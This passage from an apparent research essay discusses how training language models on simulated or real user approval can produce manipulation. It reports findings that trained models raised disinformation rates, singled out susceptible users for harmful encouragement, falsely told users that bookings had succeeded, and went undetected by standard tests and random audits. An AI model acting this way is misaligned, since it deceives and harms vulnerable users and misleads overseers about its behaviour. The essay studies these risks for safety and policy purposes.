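Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, which fell. El and Zou describe the largest change, from 1.66% to 4.79%, as a 188.6% increase in disinformation. If each percentage is based on 1,024 messages, this rise is about four times its standard error and unlikely to be chance. Llama's sales misrepresentation rose by about three pitches, which could easily be chance.

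El and Zou checked one of these results with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time, so it predicted people's average preference very well in this case. The check did not cover politics or social media, or compare groups.

This kind of training can also reward a model for offending a minority. If 11 of the 20 personas prefer a campaign statement and the other nine find it insulting, the model learns to imitate that statement, just as it would after a unanimous vote. With the second method, it also learns to predict the nine personas' objections, but nothing in the training rewards it for avoiding them. In one of El and Zou's examples, an untrained model presented a candidate as a defender of the Constitution. After training, the model wrote a statement that attacked "the radical progressive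 left". This might well offend progressives, but the model would learn to imitate a different statement only if their reaction changed the majority's choice.

Training a model on user approval can also teach it which users to exploit. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful desire, such as using drugs. A few users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and encourage them, while still giving everyone else good advice. This also happened when the details did not describe those users as gullible.

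Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored no worse than before on tests for toxicity and for telling people what they want to hear. If a chatbot gave harmful encouragement in 90% of its conversations with that 2% and never to anyone else, someone checking conversations at random would find the behaviour in only 1.8% of them.

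Attempts to prevent the manipulation had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but it could also make the manipulation subtler. In a ticket-booking task, the chatbot had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filtering, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

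Language models simulated the audience in both studies, so the trained models may have learned to please simulated people and not real ones. Williams and colleagues also decided in advance that some users would reward harmful advice. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can find susceptible people when such people exist and the model is trained on their approval, but it doesn't show how common they are. El and Zou's check suggests that simulated approval can carry over to real people, though only for sales pitches.

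### Wording that only some readers find hostile

Some wording has a hostile meaning that only part of an audience recognises. The people it targets may read it as an attack, and the author's supporters may read it as a signal, while everyone else sees nothing unusual. The author can then deny the hostile meaning, and a moderation system that predicts only the baseline reaction will let the text through.

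Accurate predictions of group differences could expose wording that offends a target group much more than the general public. An author could also use these predictions to find such wording. A large gap in predicted offence does not prove hostile intent, because groups can also read a text differently when it contains a local expression or a reference that only one generation knows. The gap is a reason to ask members of the target group what the text means to them.

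Models are currently poor at predicting which texts a group will read differently from other readers, and they often miss implied prejudice. These weaknesses hinder moderators more than authors, because an author who uses a coded phrase from his own community already knows how its members will understand it, while a moderator from outside needs help to notice it.

### Legal limits in the European Union

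Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that distort decisions in these ways by exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. An advertisement that merely insults people would rarely cause enough harm to fall under either ban.

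A separate regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It allows campaigns to target online political ads with personal data only if they collected the data from the person directly and the person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. It also forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions. These targeting rules apply only when personal data is used, so they probably don't cover a campaign that uses a model to predict how an ethnic group would react and then shows everyone the same ad.

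### Whether poor predictions protect people

Manipulators cannot use a model to find each group's weak points if it cannot predict how groups' reactions differ. On this view, better predictions would be dangerous, and researchers should not rush to improve them. The argument is somewhat persuasive for deliberate provocation, which works best when the sender knows what will anger one group and not another.

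This point applies much less to other kinds of manipulation. The most persuasive models in the trials relied on large numbers of factual claims, many of them less accurate, and the models in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned from feedback. Neither method requires predicting how a demographic group will react. A wealthy campaign can also manage without good predictions by showing several versions of an ad to real people and keeping the one that angers them most. A small charity that wants to avoid offending people is more likely to depend on the model's prediction.

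The opposing view is that poor predictions harm the groups they describe. A charity that trusts a stereotype may send a patronising appeal or avoid a subject that the group wants to discuss. A platform may dismiss a complaint because its model predicts that few people would share it. Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment provides direct evidence that misreading an audience weakens a message, since wrongly tailored messages had only half the effect of generic ones (p = 0.016). Nobody has shown that inaccurate predictions have stopped a manipulator, so there is currently better evidence that they harm people than that they protect them.

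But senders can avoid this harm by using a generic message when they can't check a prediction. That would protect a group from tailoring based on stereotypes, but it wouldn't help if the group found the generic message offensive. If a group's reactions differ sharply from the baseline, someone would still need to ask its members or predict their reactions accurately.

An experiment could compare how much predictions help writers avoid needless offence with how much they help writers provoke it. Writers assigned to each goal would revise the same mild messages on minor subjects. They would have no information about a group, a model's predictions for it, or its members' real average reactions. Members of the group would agree in advance to see messages that might annoy them, and the researchers would explain the purpose afterwards. If about 30% of readers object, the researchers would need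 about 1,300 readers per condition in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points.

If knowing a group's real reactions helped provocateurs much more than careful writers, inaccurate models would give the group some protection. If it helped careful writers at least as much, the inaccuracy would do the group more harm than good. The answer could differ between groups, so researchers would have to recruit enough members of each minority and report each group's results separately.
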